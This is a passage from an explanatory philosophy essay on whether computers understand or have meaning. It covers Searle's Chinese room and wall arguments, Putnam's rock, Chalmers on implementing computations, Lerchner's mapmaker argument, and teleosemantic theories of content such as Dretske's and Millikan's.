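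Supporters of the *brain simulator reply* replace the restaurant script with a program that simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the story. Searle imagines a man who carries out this program by opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, where each connection corresponds to a synapse, a junction between nerve cells. Chinese answers come out, but Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand them.

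Searle could report that he didn't understand Chinese in the original room, but nobody can take the place of the pipes and report whether they understand it, so we have to rely on our feeling that plumbing doesn't understand things. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn tested this feeling by imagining that surgeons replace someone's brain cells one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the cells did. He suggested that on Searle's view the person would keep talking normally but eventually stop meaning anything, though it is hard to say which chip would make the difference.

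Searle need not accept that result. He thinks it's an open question whether silicon could do what brain cells do, and chips wired to living nerves do more than a simulation on a desk. He also says we have no more reason to expect a simulated brain to understand than to expect a simulated rainstorm to make someone wet. However, an artificial heart does pump blood. The comparison with rain helps Searle only if understanding depends on the brain's materials, as wetness depends on water. If understanding depends instead on how the parts of a system affect one another, the right simulation could understand.

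### Boden and the rule book

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden built her "English reply" on the fact that the man in the room knows English, though not Chinese. In a passage from *Escaping from the Chinese Room* that appears in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Problem Set 04*, she argues that running a program involves some understanding, at least of the rule book.

Boden argues that the man needs only a small part of English. He could forget 99 per cent of his vocabulary, including "restaurant" and "chlorophyll", and do his job just as well. But he may need "find", "compare", "two", "triangular" and "window". He also has to understand sentences with "if", and very likely some way of expressing "not" and the order of events. This part of English corresponds to the programming language of a computer that gives the same answers.

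An obvious objection is that a processor is only a circuit and doesn't read its program. Searle says that an automatic door "understands instructions" from its photoelectric cell only metaphorically. On this view, the man brings his understanding of English into the room, and nothing in the computer corresponds to that understanding.

But then the man is a poor substitute for the computer. Searle asks us to imagine doing what the computer does. We can learn little about the computer from the man's experience of following the rules unless it has something like his grasp of them, in which case it understands its instructions.

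Searle could answer that his thought experiment favors the computer, because if a person who understands the rules doesn't learn Chinese from them, a circuit that understands nothing won't either. This is a good argument that the processor doesn't understand Chinese, but supporters of the systems reply never said that it did.

Boden also challenged the first premise, that programs are purely formal. In a 1988 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, she argued that what a program makes a machine do gives the program "a toehold in semantics". She meant a causal kind of meaning, not the kind in which a symbol stands for something. She suggested seeing words and sentences as "mini-programs" that start activities in the mind of someone who knows the language. On her account, learning a language means setting up causal connections between words and things, such as "cat" and the animal on the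 mat, and between words and the many unconscious procedures we use to interpret them.

Boden therefore accepts that symbols work as instructions but denies that this makes them meaningless. John Haugeland goes further and argues that we can understand a computer as executing a program only if we take its processor to respond to the commands as meaningful.

One rule might tell the man to take a triangular sign from basket two and pass it through the window. Its effects connect it with signs, baskets and a window. The corresponding machine instruction has effects on cells and registers, which is the kind of meaning that Sloman found in addresses and operation codes. Boden's argument is a reason to reject the view that a running program has no meaning at all for the machine. It doesn't show that any symbol in the room is about hamburgers, because none of the rule's effects involve them. To show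 that, we need the other part of her account, the connections between words and things. In one version of her example, the man sits inside a robot, and when he follows the English rules, beansprouts get thrown into a wok, so the effects of those rules do involve food.

Haugeland's point also depends on a standard of correct execution. If the man hands out the wrong sign, he has broken a rule he understood and may notice his mistake. Turner's argument about malfunctions suggests that the standard for a processor may still come from its designer.

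*Understanding the Chinese Room*, an essay on a personal website, objects that Searle's sample rule, about putting a squiggle from one basket next to a squoggle from another, suits a crude translation program of the 1950s. A rule from a program like Schank's might tell the man to open a book called "Restaurant procedures" and turn to the section on waiters, which would give him a strong hint about the subject. Searle could remove the hint by applying McDermott's renaming test and calling the section "section 4 of book 12". The man would no longer know that the section was about waiters, but the links between the books and sections would remain.

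### Rapaport and links between symbols

William Rapaport thinks links of this general kind can amount to understanding. In *How to Pass a Turing Test* (2000), he answers the Chinese room with a theory he calls *syntactic semantics*. Semantics normally concerns relations between symbols and things. But when you see a hamburger, the light from it causes a state in your brain, and you connect the word "hamburger" with that state, so both ends of the connection are internal. Rapaport counts relations among internal symbols as syntax, including symbols that the senses cause, so he concludes that syntax can be enough for understanding.

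Rapaport compares the man in the room with Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in early childhood. Keller's teacher spelled words into her hand, but at first they were little more than finger movements to her. Then her teacher spelled "water" into one hand while water from a pump ran over the other, and Keller realised that the movements named what she was feeling. On Rapaport's account, she already had internal representations of the water and of the touches that spelled the word, and she now linked the two and grasped that one could name the other.

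The theory gives a plausible account of what the man in the room lacks. He knows how hamburgers look and taste, and he has seen the Chinese symbol for them, but he doesn't connect the two. If a friend told him what the symbol meant, he would make the connection and understand the symbol. Searle says that what he has in English and lacks in Chinese is knowledge of what the words mean. Rapaport says more about what that knowledge involves.

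Searle would object that linking symbols to other symbols gives a computer only more symbols. The man links a symbol to his memory of real hamburgers, which is already about something. A computer may have nothing that is already about something. The permutation result also shows that even a very large network of links can fit more than one subject.

Symbols caused by the senses may help here, but the link between a hamburger and the symbol it causes is not a link between two internal symbols. Two computers could have exactly the same internal links even if one got its input from a camera in a kitchen and the other got the same numbers from engineers who made them up. If only internal links matter, both computers would understand equally well. Rapaport can accept this, because he is interested in understanding from the thinker's point of view, and neither computer could detect the difference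 from inside. But if the first computer's symbols are about food and the second's are not, the internal links can't explain why. Rapaport's theory is therefore more convincing as an account of understanding than as an account of reference.

### From form to no meaning

Searle's third premise is that form is not *enough* for content. But he often draws the stronger conclusion that computers have no content of their own. In the 1980 paper he writes that a computer's understanding is "zero" rather than partial, and that whatever aboutness it seems to have is solely in the minds of its programmers and users. The premise doesn't support this by itself. A computer could still have content even if its form isn't enough to give it any, just as some printed paper is a banknote even though being printed on paper isn't enough to make something a banknote.

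We can test the step by applying it to brains. When someone reads the word "hamburger", each neuron responds to chemicals from its neighbours. It would respond the same way if a scientist supplied those chemicals with a pipette, so it isn't responding to the word's meaning or to actual hamburgers. If a system could have no content because its parts respond only to local physical causes, people would have no content either. The inventor Ray Kurzweil turned Searle's argument around in much this way. The Churchlands similarly observed that no neuron understands English, although the whole brain does.

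Searle therefore needs a further premise that separates brains from computers, and in 1990 he supplied one: "Brains cause minds." Some kinds of thirst, for example, occur when angiotensin II makes certain neurons fire in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. Searle infers that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to those of brains. He thinks that understanding also depends on biology, as photosynthesis and milk production do. A program can run on chips, water pipes or old beer cans, so running it doesn't guarantee that the hardware has the causal powers of a brain.

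For Searle, the important difference between brains and computers is that the definition of a program leaves out the physical properties on which minds depend. His argument doesn't rest on the inability of a computer's parts to understand meaning, since neurons can't understand it either. The position is coherent, and it doesn't imply that only living things can think. Searle allows that Martians with a different chemistry might think, and perhaps machines built from silicon.

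But Searle doesn't say which of the brain's powers a machine would need in order to understand, so we can't check whether a particular computer has them. He compares the requirement to saying that an electric engine must match a petrol engine's power output to drive a car as fast. Engineers can measure power output, but nobody has a way to measure the power to produce understanding.

Boden argues that the brain's chemistry matters only for the information it carries. The psychologist Steven Pinker says the pattern of connections between neurons is what matters. If either is right, other materials could do the same job. Cole objects that natural selection depends on how animals behave. If a system could behave just as well without understanding anything, selection could not have favoured understanding as such. Searle could reply that understanding was how animal brains came to produce the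 behaviour, but this would leave open whether a machine that behaved the same way would understand.

Without the premise about brains, Searle can conclude that running a program doesn't guarantee meaning. To show that a given machine's symbols have only the meaning people give them, he would also have to rule out every other possible source of meaning, such as the machine's connections with the world or the history that gave its symbols their functions.

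### What the man doesn't know

The man's ignorance is good evidence that he doesn't understand the Chinese symbols, but weaker evidence about whether the symbols mean anything. Cole gives the example of a photograph of Turing, which is still of Turing even if someone thinks it shows another man. In another of his examples, a robot produces the sentence "I am now in the clock-room" partly because it is in that room. Cole suggests that this causal connection makes the sentence about that robot, even if a reader thinks it is about another one. Searle would probably answer that such meaning is derived. He would need a separate argument for that, because the man's ignorance of what a symbol is about doesn't show that it is about nothing.

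Searle thinks a state can have original meaning only if it is at least potentially conscious. In 2010 he described the Chinese room as showing that running a program isn't enough for "consciousness or intentionality". Cole observes that the original argument was about understanding and doesn't directly support this wider conclusion. Dennett thinks Searle confused the claim that we can't get meaning from form with the claim that we can't get *consciousness* of meaning from form.

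Some of the claims could be true of the robot while others are false. Its symbol might be about hamburgers because of how the robot deals with them, and the robot might use the symbol well enough for us to say that it understands, yet have no conscious experience. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks that a robot with well-connected symbols could still lack the feeling of understanding. Someone who agrees with him can consistently hold that the robot's symbols refer to things.

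In his 1980 argument, Searle granted that computers have syntax. He withdrew that concession in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, arguing that a wall could count as running a word processor if someone chose to describe it that way.

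## A wall said to run a word processor

In his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, Searle said the wall behind him was running WordStar, a popular word processor of the 1980s, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the structure of the program. A big enough wall, he said, would be running every program, including any that runs in a brain.

Searle meant this as a problem for the textbook definition of a computer, which requires only that we can treat a thing's states as 0s and 1s and its changes as steps between them. Engineers define a carburettor by its physical effects, so nobody can make one out of pigeons. But on the textbook definition, pigeons trained to peck in the right order would be a computer, and so would a wall. Searle concluded that syntax, like meaning, depends on an observer. An object found in nature might be shaped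 like a chair, but it functions as a chair only for people who use it as one. Similarly, he thought a pattern in a brain that matched a program would be a computation only if someone treated it as one.

Searle thought a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. He didn't think this would help, because a physical state would still be computational only relative to a role that someone gave it. So his claim that computation depends on an observer could be true even if the wall isn't running WordStar.

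### Putnam's rock

Searle didn't say which movements of the molecules match WordStar. Hilary Putnam had published a method for constructing such a match two years earlier, in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) recount in *From Maps to Metabolism* that Putnam had done more than any other philosopher to establish the view that the mind is a kind of program, and that he rejected this view in *Representation and Reality*.

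The recipe is for a *finite-state automaton*, an abstract machine that consists of a list of states and a rule for which state comes next. Suppose the rule is that A leads to B and B leads to A, and the physical object is a rock between 12:00 and 12:05. We call the range of detailed physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute s1, the range for the second minute s2, and so on to s5. Light and gravity from the rock's surroundings keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same state twice, and the ranges don't overlap. We define "A" as being in s1, s3 or s5, and "B" as being in s2 or s4. The rock has then gone through A-B-A-B-A, as the rule requires.

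The same rock runs other automata under other groupings. If s1 and s4 count as "red", s2 and s5 as "green", and s3 as "amber", the rock has worked as a simple traffic light. WordStar would need far more ranges, but the method would be the same.

Some people object that "s1, s3 or s5" is not a natural state of a rock. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, doesn't rely on this objection, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would do the job. (A high voltage in a chip also covers a huge number of different arrangements of electrons.)

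Another objection is that we can match the rock to WordStar only by first working out what WordStar does at every step and then attaching the results to the rock's states. The essay *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* points out that a list of whole numbers would do just as well as the rock, with step N matched to the number N. *Caio Petroncini's Shortform* contrasts the rock with a processor, where the scheme that turns voltages into digits is fixed before any program runs and is the same for every program. This explains why nobody can write a letter on a wall. But Searle could answer that it only shows which descriptions people find useful, so refuting him requires a difference between the rock and the processor themselves.

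### What the rock would have done

Chalmers finds such a difference in what the two would have done in other circumstances. A system runs an automaton only if each of its states reliably leads to the next, however the system came to be in that state. The rock fails this test. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, the rock would have cooled a little and entered states outside s2, and Putnam's recipe doesn't specify what those states would have led to.

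Many automata also have states that a particular run never reaches. Suppose our traffic light has a further rule that FLASHING leads to OFF. Nothing in the rock corresponds to FLASHING, so we can't say the rock would have gone from FLASHING to OFF. Putnam's recipe reproduces one run of the automaton, much as a video of a chess game reproduces the moves but can't respond to a different move.

Chalmers then shows that this condition is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose the rock contains a "clock", which is any part that goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a "dial", which is any part that stays where it is set. With the dial at 1, the clock's states stand for RED, GREEN, AMBER and so on. With the dial at 2, we can let the clock's first state stand for FLASHING and its second for OFF. Then the rock would have gone from FLASHING to OFF if the dial had been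 at 2. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore runs every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers responds that these automata are too simple to describe a mind. Each state has only one successor, so the automaton can only follow a line of states that ends in a loop.

A word processor takes input, and Putnam accepted that we can't label inputs and outputs however we like. This already counts against the wall, which has no keyboard or screen. For systems with inputs and outputs, Putnam claimed only that any system with the right outputs for its inputs runs every automaton with those inputs and outputs. Chalmers finds that this is true of any system that has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs. He imagines a device that prints 0 whatever number it receives, and another that works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If the first device keeps a record of its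 inputs, we can label each possible record with the state the second device would be in after the same inputs. These labels stay correct whatever numbers come in, so by this standard the first device is testing for primes.

To exclude such cases, Chalmers also requires the system's parts to match the program's parts. The state of a program like WordStar consists of many separate values, and rules define how each value depends on the others. A system runs the program only if each value has its own region of the system and these regions would affect one another according to the rules for every possible combination of values. On a PC, one memory cell might hold the third letter of a document and another the position of the cursor. Changing the letter changes one character on the screen and leaves the cursor where it is. If we move the cursor instead, the next letter typed appears somewhere else,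 whatever the document contains. We can't give a wall this structure by sorting its overall states into groups.

A system could get round the new condition only if every part kept a record of the previous state of every part. With three parts, the records would triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. The system would soon outgrow the known universe, so Chalmers thinks no physically possible system could pass the test this way.

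He admits that the definition has two problems, though neither supports the claim that the wall runs a word processor. The definition would still include one of those impossibly large systems, which he thinks it shouldn't. It is also too strict for many ordinary computers, which move a value from one part of memory to another while a program runs.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied to Chalmers with a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited period every open system goes through the *trace* of an automaton's run, the series of states the automaton passes through. Bishop and Nasuto use the rock to attack the idea that running the right program is enough for consciousness, since rocks, clouds and rivers would then be conscious too. If we answer that the rock would have behaved differently in other circumstances, we have to explain why that matters to what it experiences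 now. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin about whether blocking a connection that a machine isn't using could take away the experience it is having.

This question is hard for people who think experience depends on computation, but it is much easier to answer for word processing. If a machine shows the right letters for the keys someone happens to press but would have ignored any other key, it isn't running WordStar.

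### One gate, two functions

Chalmers's conditions allow a system to run several programs at once. He accepts that computation depends on an observer in the weak sense that people can choose which of the correct descriptions to use. Bishop and Nasuto think the dependence is stronger, and they illustrate it with a logic gate, one of the small circuits that make up a processor. The gate's output is high (5 volts) only when both its inputs are high.

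| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If high counts as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If high counts as 0, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. Asking what the gate would have done with other inputs doesn't help us choose, because both descriptions are correct for all four input combinations.

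The ambiguity is still far smaller than the rock's. No labelling of the voltages makes this gate compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. That function gives 1 in two of the four cases, but the gate produces one voltage in three cases and the other in only one. Bishop and Nasuto note that fewer functions fit a system as it becomes more complex, but that its function still depends on which voltage counts as 1.

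Swapping the digits can change what a larger circuit computes. Suppose an adder handles eight-digit binary numbers and drops any final carry. If we count high voltage as 0 instead of 1 throughout, the same circuit gives the sum of its inputs plus one, so 2 and 2 make 5. Someone who bought it as an adder and used the wrong convention would get wrong answers even though the circuit was not faulty.

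The philosophers Oron Shagrir and Mark Sprevak have argued that we need content to settle which function a device computes. For example, a bank might use our gate in a vault that opens only when two people turn their keys. A high input means that someone has turned a key, and a high output opens the door, so it is natural to say that the gate computes AND. A burglar alarm might use an identical gate to monitor two windows. A high input means that a window is closed, and a low output rings the alarm. The alarm therefore rings if either window is open, so it is natural to say that the gate computes OR.

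Shagrir also describes a gate that distinguishes three ranges of voltage. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and in the middle range otherwise. If we group the middle range with the low one and call them both 0, the gate computes AND. If we group the middle range with the high one and call them both 1, it computes OR. This time the two descriptions differ in which voltages count as the same symbol, as well as in what each symbol is called.

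If Shagrir and Sprevak are right, we need the content of a machine's states to identify which computation it carries out, so we can't explain that content just by saying which computation it is. But this doesn't establish Searle's claim that computation depends on an observer, because he would still need to show that the content does. In the alarm, a low voltage goes with an open window because of a switch on the frame, and the switch works whether or not anyone is interpreting it.

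Gualtiero Piccinini, another philosopher, defines computation without referring to what a computer's states represent. On his view, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to handle "digits" according to a rule, where digits are states that the mechanism itself responds to differently. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, explain that the names "0" and "1" are arbitrary on this account, but the way the mechanism processes its physical states determines which ones count as the same digit.

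Piccinini would therefore look at the larger mechanism that contains Shagrir's gate to find out how to group the gate's voltages. If the gate's output goes to a lock that opens only at high voltage, the middle range has the same effect as the low one. We can learn this by testing the lock, without asking what any of the voltages mean.

This reply works well for the grouping of voltages, but less well for our original gate, where the two descriptions group the voltages in the same way. A supporter of Piccinini can say that the gate does one thing and that "AND" and "OR" are two names for it, given two ways of writing down the digits. But engineers want to say that the gate in the vault and the gate in the alarm compute different functions. The disagreement seems to us to be partly about how to use the word "compute", since both sides can accept the same facts about the voltages, the lock and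 the windows.

Piccinini's account also requires the mechanism to have a function, so that a broken adder still counts as an adder. A PC presumably gets its function from the people who designed it and those who use it. So although his account does without content, it doesn't show that every fact about a computer is independent of people.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, uses the observer claim to argue that running a program cannot produce experience. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, though the paper states that its conclusions are his own. It attracted unusual attention for a work of philosophy, with 28,304 downloads in six weeks according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026). We can reconstruct the main argument as follows:

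1. A machine carries out a computation only under a mapping from its physical states to abstract states, such as "1" or "red".
2. Abstract states are concepts, and concepts exist only in beings that have experiences. People form the concept of red by picking out what many experiences of red have in common.
3. Physics doesn't supply symbols. A transistor can settle at 5 volts by itself, but someone has to decide that a whole range of voltages will count as the single symbol "1". Lerchner calls this step *alphabetization*, and calls the agent who takes it the *mapmaker*.
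4. Computation therefore presupposes an agent that already has experiences.
5. A process that presupposes experience cannot be what produces it, so running a program cannot produce experience.

Lerchner adds an argument about causes. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, never because something hurts. The machine would do the same if its symbols referred to nothing, so he concludes that their content has no effect. This is the formality claim applied to experience. He compares a computer that simulates a brain with one that simulates photosynthesis, which makes no glucose. He accepts that a machine might be conscious, but he thinks this would be due to its physical constitution and not its program.

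Lerchner considers the objection that consciousness might emerge from a complex program as wetness emerges from water molecules. He answers that wetness comes from physical interactions between the molecules, whereas a description doesn't turn into the thing it describes by becoming more complicated. Another objection is that neural networks don't use symbols. He replies that they run on numbers in a standard floating-point format, and each of those numbers is a symbol from a finite set. He thinks even an analogue clock is only moving metal until someone takes the position of its hands to mean three o'clock.

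Lerchner answers Piccinini with the example of a device that steps through a series of voltages in an order set by its physics. Depending on the key we use to interpret it, the series could be a melody, the same melody played backwards, or a list of stock market prices. Lerchner concludes that the physics doesn't determine which computation the device is carrying out, and that Piccinini's "digits" are divisions that a mapmaker has imposed.

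### Testing the tune

We can test the example against Chalmers's conditions. Suppose four voltages stand for the notes C, D, E and G, and the device plays them in that order. A key that turns C into G, D into E, E into D and G into C gives us the tune backwards. Now suppose the device plays C, C, D instead. The key gives G, G, E, but the new tune backwards is D, C, C. Like Putnam's labels for the rock, the key worked for only one run. If the tune repeats a note, as in C, D, C, E, no key would work even once, because the voltage for C would have to stand for E the first time and D the second.

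The stock market reading is different because its key, which assigns a price to each voltage, works for every series the device could produce. No test of the device will show that the voltages stand for notes rather than prices. This is the permutation result again, and it concerns what the symbols stand for. It doesn't show that someone had to divide the device's states into four symbols, since the note and price keys divide them in the same way.

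Ma and Kanai make a more general criticism along these lines. They distinguish naming a state from identifying it by what happens when we change it. The machine behaves the same whatever we call its states, so a name can't be wrong about the machine, but a way of dividing up those states can be if it predicts effects that don't occur.

Lerchner gives the example of a voltage rising from 2.0 to 2.1 volts. He says that something really happens in the circuit, but it makes no difference to the computation because the mapmaker has decided to treat the two voltages as the same symbol. In a working chip, however, the next gate also gives the same output for both. An engineer chose the design, but the gate now works this way by itself. If its threshold were 2.05 volts, an engineer who counted 2.0 and 2.1 as the same symbol would be mistaken, and programs would go wrong.

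Lerchner anticipates part of this reply, accepting that physical systems have stable states but arguing that we turn a state into a symbol as soon as we pick it out as a "readout" or a "hidden state". Ma and Kanai answer that this treats two different activities as equally arbitrary. They concede that investigators have to choose where a system begins and ends, which variables to measure and which changes to test. But every science makes such choices, and an experiment can show that they were bad.

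They also describe a network of the kind the physicist John Hopfield proposed in 1982, which stores patterns as stable states. If we disturb a few of its nodes, the connections between nodes usually restore the pattern. A table could list the same outputs for the same inputs, but if we changed an entry, nothing in the table would correct it. We find this difference by interfering with the two systems, and it doesn't depend on what we call their parts.

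Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner against Piccinini. They argue that if two different machines carry out the same computation, the computation can't be identical to either machine. It must be an abstract type that both belong to, and someone has to decide which machines belong to it. They grant that natural selection narrows the range of suitable descriptions for a brain, but they think several incompatible descriptions will always remain, as they do for the gate.

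If the first part of this argument worked, it would also apply to hearts. Hearts belong to an abstract type, pumps, and people decided what the word "pump" covers, but hearts pumped blood before there were any words. The second part is right that a machine may have no single correct description, but a machine with several correct descriptions can still have many incorrect ones. For example, it would be incorrect to say that our gate computes "exclusive or".

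### Where the argument against machine experience fails

Lerchner's conclusion doesn't follow even if nothing counts as a computation without a mapmaker. Whether a plant is a weed depends on what gardeners want, but the plant can grow without them. Similarly, the word "computation" might apply to a process only because of people, but the process goes on without them. If a process with that organization can produce experience, it will do so whatever we call it.

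Lerchner answers that any experience would then be due to the chip's material, whichever algorithm it runs. But running a different algorithm sends currents through different transistors in a different order. So Lerchner's answer, like Searle's reply to the Churchlands, leaves out the middle position that a pattern of causes and effects in the hardware could be enough.

The second premise is also doubtful. Lerchner says that when a program sorts data into groups without human labels, its group for red is only a dense region in a space of numbers, because no experience of red holds it together. That may be true of red, but it is less plausible for concepts such as "prime number" or "AND", which don't seem to summarize any particular kind of experience. And whether a machine could have the concept of red without already being conscious is part of what the argument is supposed to settle. Bishop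 and Nasuto mention that a critic, Seraphina, has accused Lerchner of circularity. They reply that it is his opponents who argue in a circle, because they count artificial systems as conscious only by assuming that the right computation is enough. That may be fair criticism of some opponents, but it isn't a reason to accept his premise.

Chalmers's reply defeats the argument as a proof that programs can't produce experience, but it doesn't prove that they can. He calls it neither implausible nor obvious that minds arise from causal organization, and Ma and Kanai also leave the question open. The comparison with photosynthesis, like Searle's simulated rainstorm, counts against programs producing experience only if it matters what a system is made of, which is the point in dispute.

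Lerchner writes that a robot with sensors and motors solves the reference part of the problem, because it can connect its internal symbols with data from the outside world. He denies that this gives the robot any experience of what its symbols stand for. His claim about reference is hard to reconcile with his statement that physical symbols have no content except in the mind of a mapmaker, unless the robot's symbols can refer to things without having content. But the claim means that even if his argument about experience worked, it wouldn't show that a robot's symbols refer to nothing.

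### Instructions and the observer

Searle saw that his view raises a puzzle. People often explain what a computer does by naming the program it is running. In the text editor vi, for example, pressing x normally deletes a character, while in Emacs, another editor, it types an x. If pressing x deletes a character, it seems right to say that this happened because the machine is running vi. But if a machine runs a program only in the sense that an observer interprets it that way, it is unclear how the program can explain what the machine does.

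His answer is that such explanations refer indirectly to the programmer. He compares them to explaining why a book begins with a remark about happy families by saying that it is *Anna Karenina*. This kind of explanation works better for a printed book than for an editor. Tolstoy's choices explain the fixed words on the page, but vi responds to thousands of combinations of keys that no programmer ever tried. To predict what it will do, we need to know how its states lead to one another, which is the structure that Chalmers describes. The x key would still delete a character if a freak electrical fault, rather than a programmer, had put the same patterns into memory.

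Searle also says that a person who works through long division step by step really follows rules, whereas a mechanical computer "is not literally following any rules at all". If he is right, the instruction to compare the 17 in Rex's record with another 17 is an instruction only because people read it that way. The claim that data structures are only instructions would then also describe how people read the machine.

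On Chalmers's account, a computer running the dog program contains parts that would send control to cell 110 if the two numbers matched and to cell 103 if they didn't. An unplugged computer doesn't have this organization, and neither does a wall. Smith's point about program and data still applies, so we may not be able to tell from the organization which patterns to call instructions. But anyone who says that the record makes the machine do something is describing a fact about the machine, and so has to give up the strong form of the observer claim.

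## A coin detector moved to another country

The organization of the dog program doesn't determine what the 17 in Rex's record is about. Dennett uses a soft-drink machine to ask what could determine what an internal state is about. When someone inserts a US quarter, a sensor puts the machine into a state Dennett calls Q, which leads it to accept the coin. He calls the machine a "two-bitser", because "two bits" is American slang for 25 cents.

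The device mistakenly goes into Q for some metal slugs and rejects some good quarters. The owners accept these errors because no coin tester is foolproof, and a better one would cost more than the slugs cost them.

Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama to take quarter-balboas. These coins have the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as US quarters, and differ only in their design and writing. The machine goes into Q for both coins, as it would have in the United States. There a quarter-balboa was a kind of slug, but in Panama, Dennett says, the US quarter is the slug. (Panama actually accepts US coins too, so the story simplifies a little.) The inside of the machine hasn't changed, but people now rely on Q to do a different job.

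It is hard to say when Q stopped meaning "US quarter". It could have been when the new owner bought the machine, when a mechanic installed it, or when the first quarter-balboa went in. Dennett thinks the device detects quarters, rather than quarters and slugs, only because its designers, builders, owners and users share that intention. If they disagree for a while, no other fact determines what Q means. Q therefore looks like a clear case of borrowed meaning. Several philosophers have tried to explain how a state could have such a function without anyone assigning it.

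### The disjunction problem

According to the simplest theory that makes no reference to people, a state means whatever causes it. Q would then mean "a US quarter, a quarter-balboa or a slug of the right kind". It would be correct whichever of these objects caused it, so the machine could never be fooled. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because the theory produces meanings joined by "or".

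The same thing happens with people. If a horse at dusk makes someone think "dog", the theory implies that the thought meant "dog or horse at dusk" and was therefore true. To explain why this matters, Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that getting things right amounts to something like meaning only if the system could also have got them wrong.

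### Dretske and the job of indicating

Dretske started from a relation he called *indication*. A state indicates a condition if, given certain background circumstances, the state occurs only when the condition holds. A compass needle indicates north even if nobody reads it. According to course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, Dretske credited the compass with a thin sort of original meaning. But indication can't be false. If nearby iron makes the needle point somewhere else, it doesn't indicate north.

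To allow for error, Dretske said that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that most theories of this kind define functions by history. The function of hearts is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because natural selection preserved hearts for their pumping. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function, so we can say it is failing. Likewise, a state can fail to indicate what it has the function of indicating.

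Dretske tested the idea on sea bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field and so guide the bacteria down into sediment with little oxygen. If we hold a bar magnet nearby, we can lead them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. Whether this is a natural case of error depends on how we describe the magnets' job. They have failed if their job is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but have done it perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Natural selection doesn't help us choose, because the magnets did the first job by doing the second.

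Dretske answered in 1986 that a creature can represent something definite only if it can learn new ways of detecting it. For example, a rat might learn to recognise a cat by its smell, then by its footsteps, then by the bell on its collar. On his view, the rat's inner state means the cat, which is what the signs have in common. It can't mean "this smell, these footsteps or this bell", because the rat can always add to the list. Critics have questioned whether this solves the problem, and it seems to imply that the senses an animal is born with can't be wrong. Dretske later dropped it as a general requirement.

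### Millikan and the users of a state

The philosopher Ruth Millikan considers both what produces a state and what uses it. On her theory, a producer passes a representation to a consumer, and the representation's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that led natural selection or learning to preserve it. David Papineau illustrates this in *Teleosemantics* with monkeys that climb trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another, and look down when they hear a third. The first call means that there is a leopard, because climbing a tree is the right response to a leopard. The second means that there is an eagle, and the third that there is a snake.

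Users don't always settle the content so clearly. A frog's eyes respond to anything small, dark and moving, and the frog then darts out its tongue. The tongue's job is to bring in food, so Millikan takes the signal from the eyes to mean that there is frog food at that spot. On Millikan's view, a frog that snaps at a drifting scrap of paper has made an error. Karen Neander, who defended a rival version of the theory, took the signal to mean that there is something small, dark and moving. She argued that a frog's eyes can't respond to nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured eyes that did. On Neander's view, the frog is right about the paper, though a frog with brain damage that tries to eat an experimenter's hand is wrong.

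A story by Paul Pietroski is a harder case for Millikan's theory. Colour-blind creatures called kimu acquire a mutation that puts them into an enjoyable state when they see red. They climb a hill every morning to enjoy the sunrise, and so happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only because it keeps the kimu away from the snorf, so on Millikan's theory the state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction. Pietroski objects that if we planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. Millikan accepts that the state is about snorf. She says we have to distinguish what causes a state from what it represents, since a tortoise can recognise something as food even though nutritional value is invisible.

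The dispute about the frog also applies to the coin machine. Its sensor can respond only to size, weight and metal, but the owner profits only if the coin is money. On Neander's approach, Q means "a disc of this size, weight and metal" in both countries, so Q is never an error for either coin. On Millikan's, Q is about money that the owner can spend, so its content changes when the machine moves.

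Theories based on history can also explain why it is hard to say when Q's meaning changed. Natural selection once favoured the forelimbs of a penguin's ancestors for flying, but flying is no longer the function of a penguin's flippers. Some philosophers therefore hold that only recent selection determines a trait's function. If a similar view applies to machines, Q would still mean "US quarter" when the machine arrived in Panama, and would come to mean "quarter-balboa" as the owner kept the machine because it took quarter-balboas. The change need not have happened on an exact day, just as no particular penguin was the first whose wings were for swimming.

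### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Jerry Fodor thought natural selection couldn't solve the disjunction problem. Suppose every small, dark, moving thing near a frog is a fly. Snapping at flies is then exactly as useful to the frog as snapping at small, dark, moving things, and we can describe the function of its eyes either way. In a passage Dennett quotes, Fodor says "Darwin doesn't care" which story we tell.

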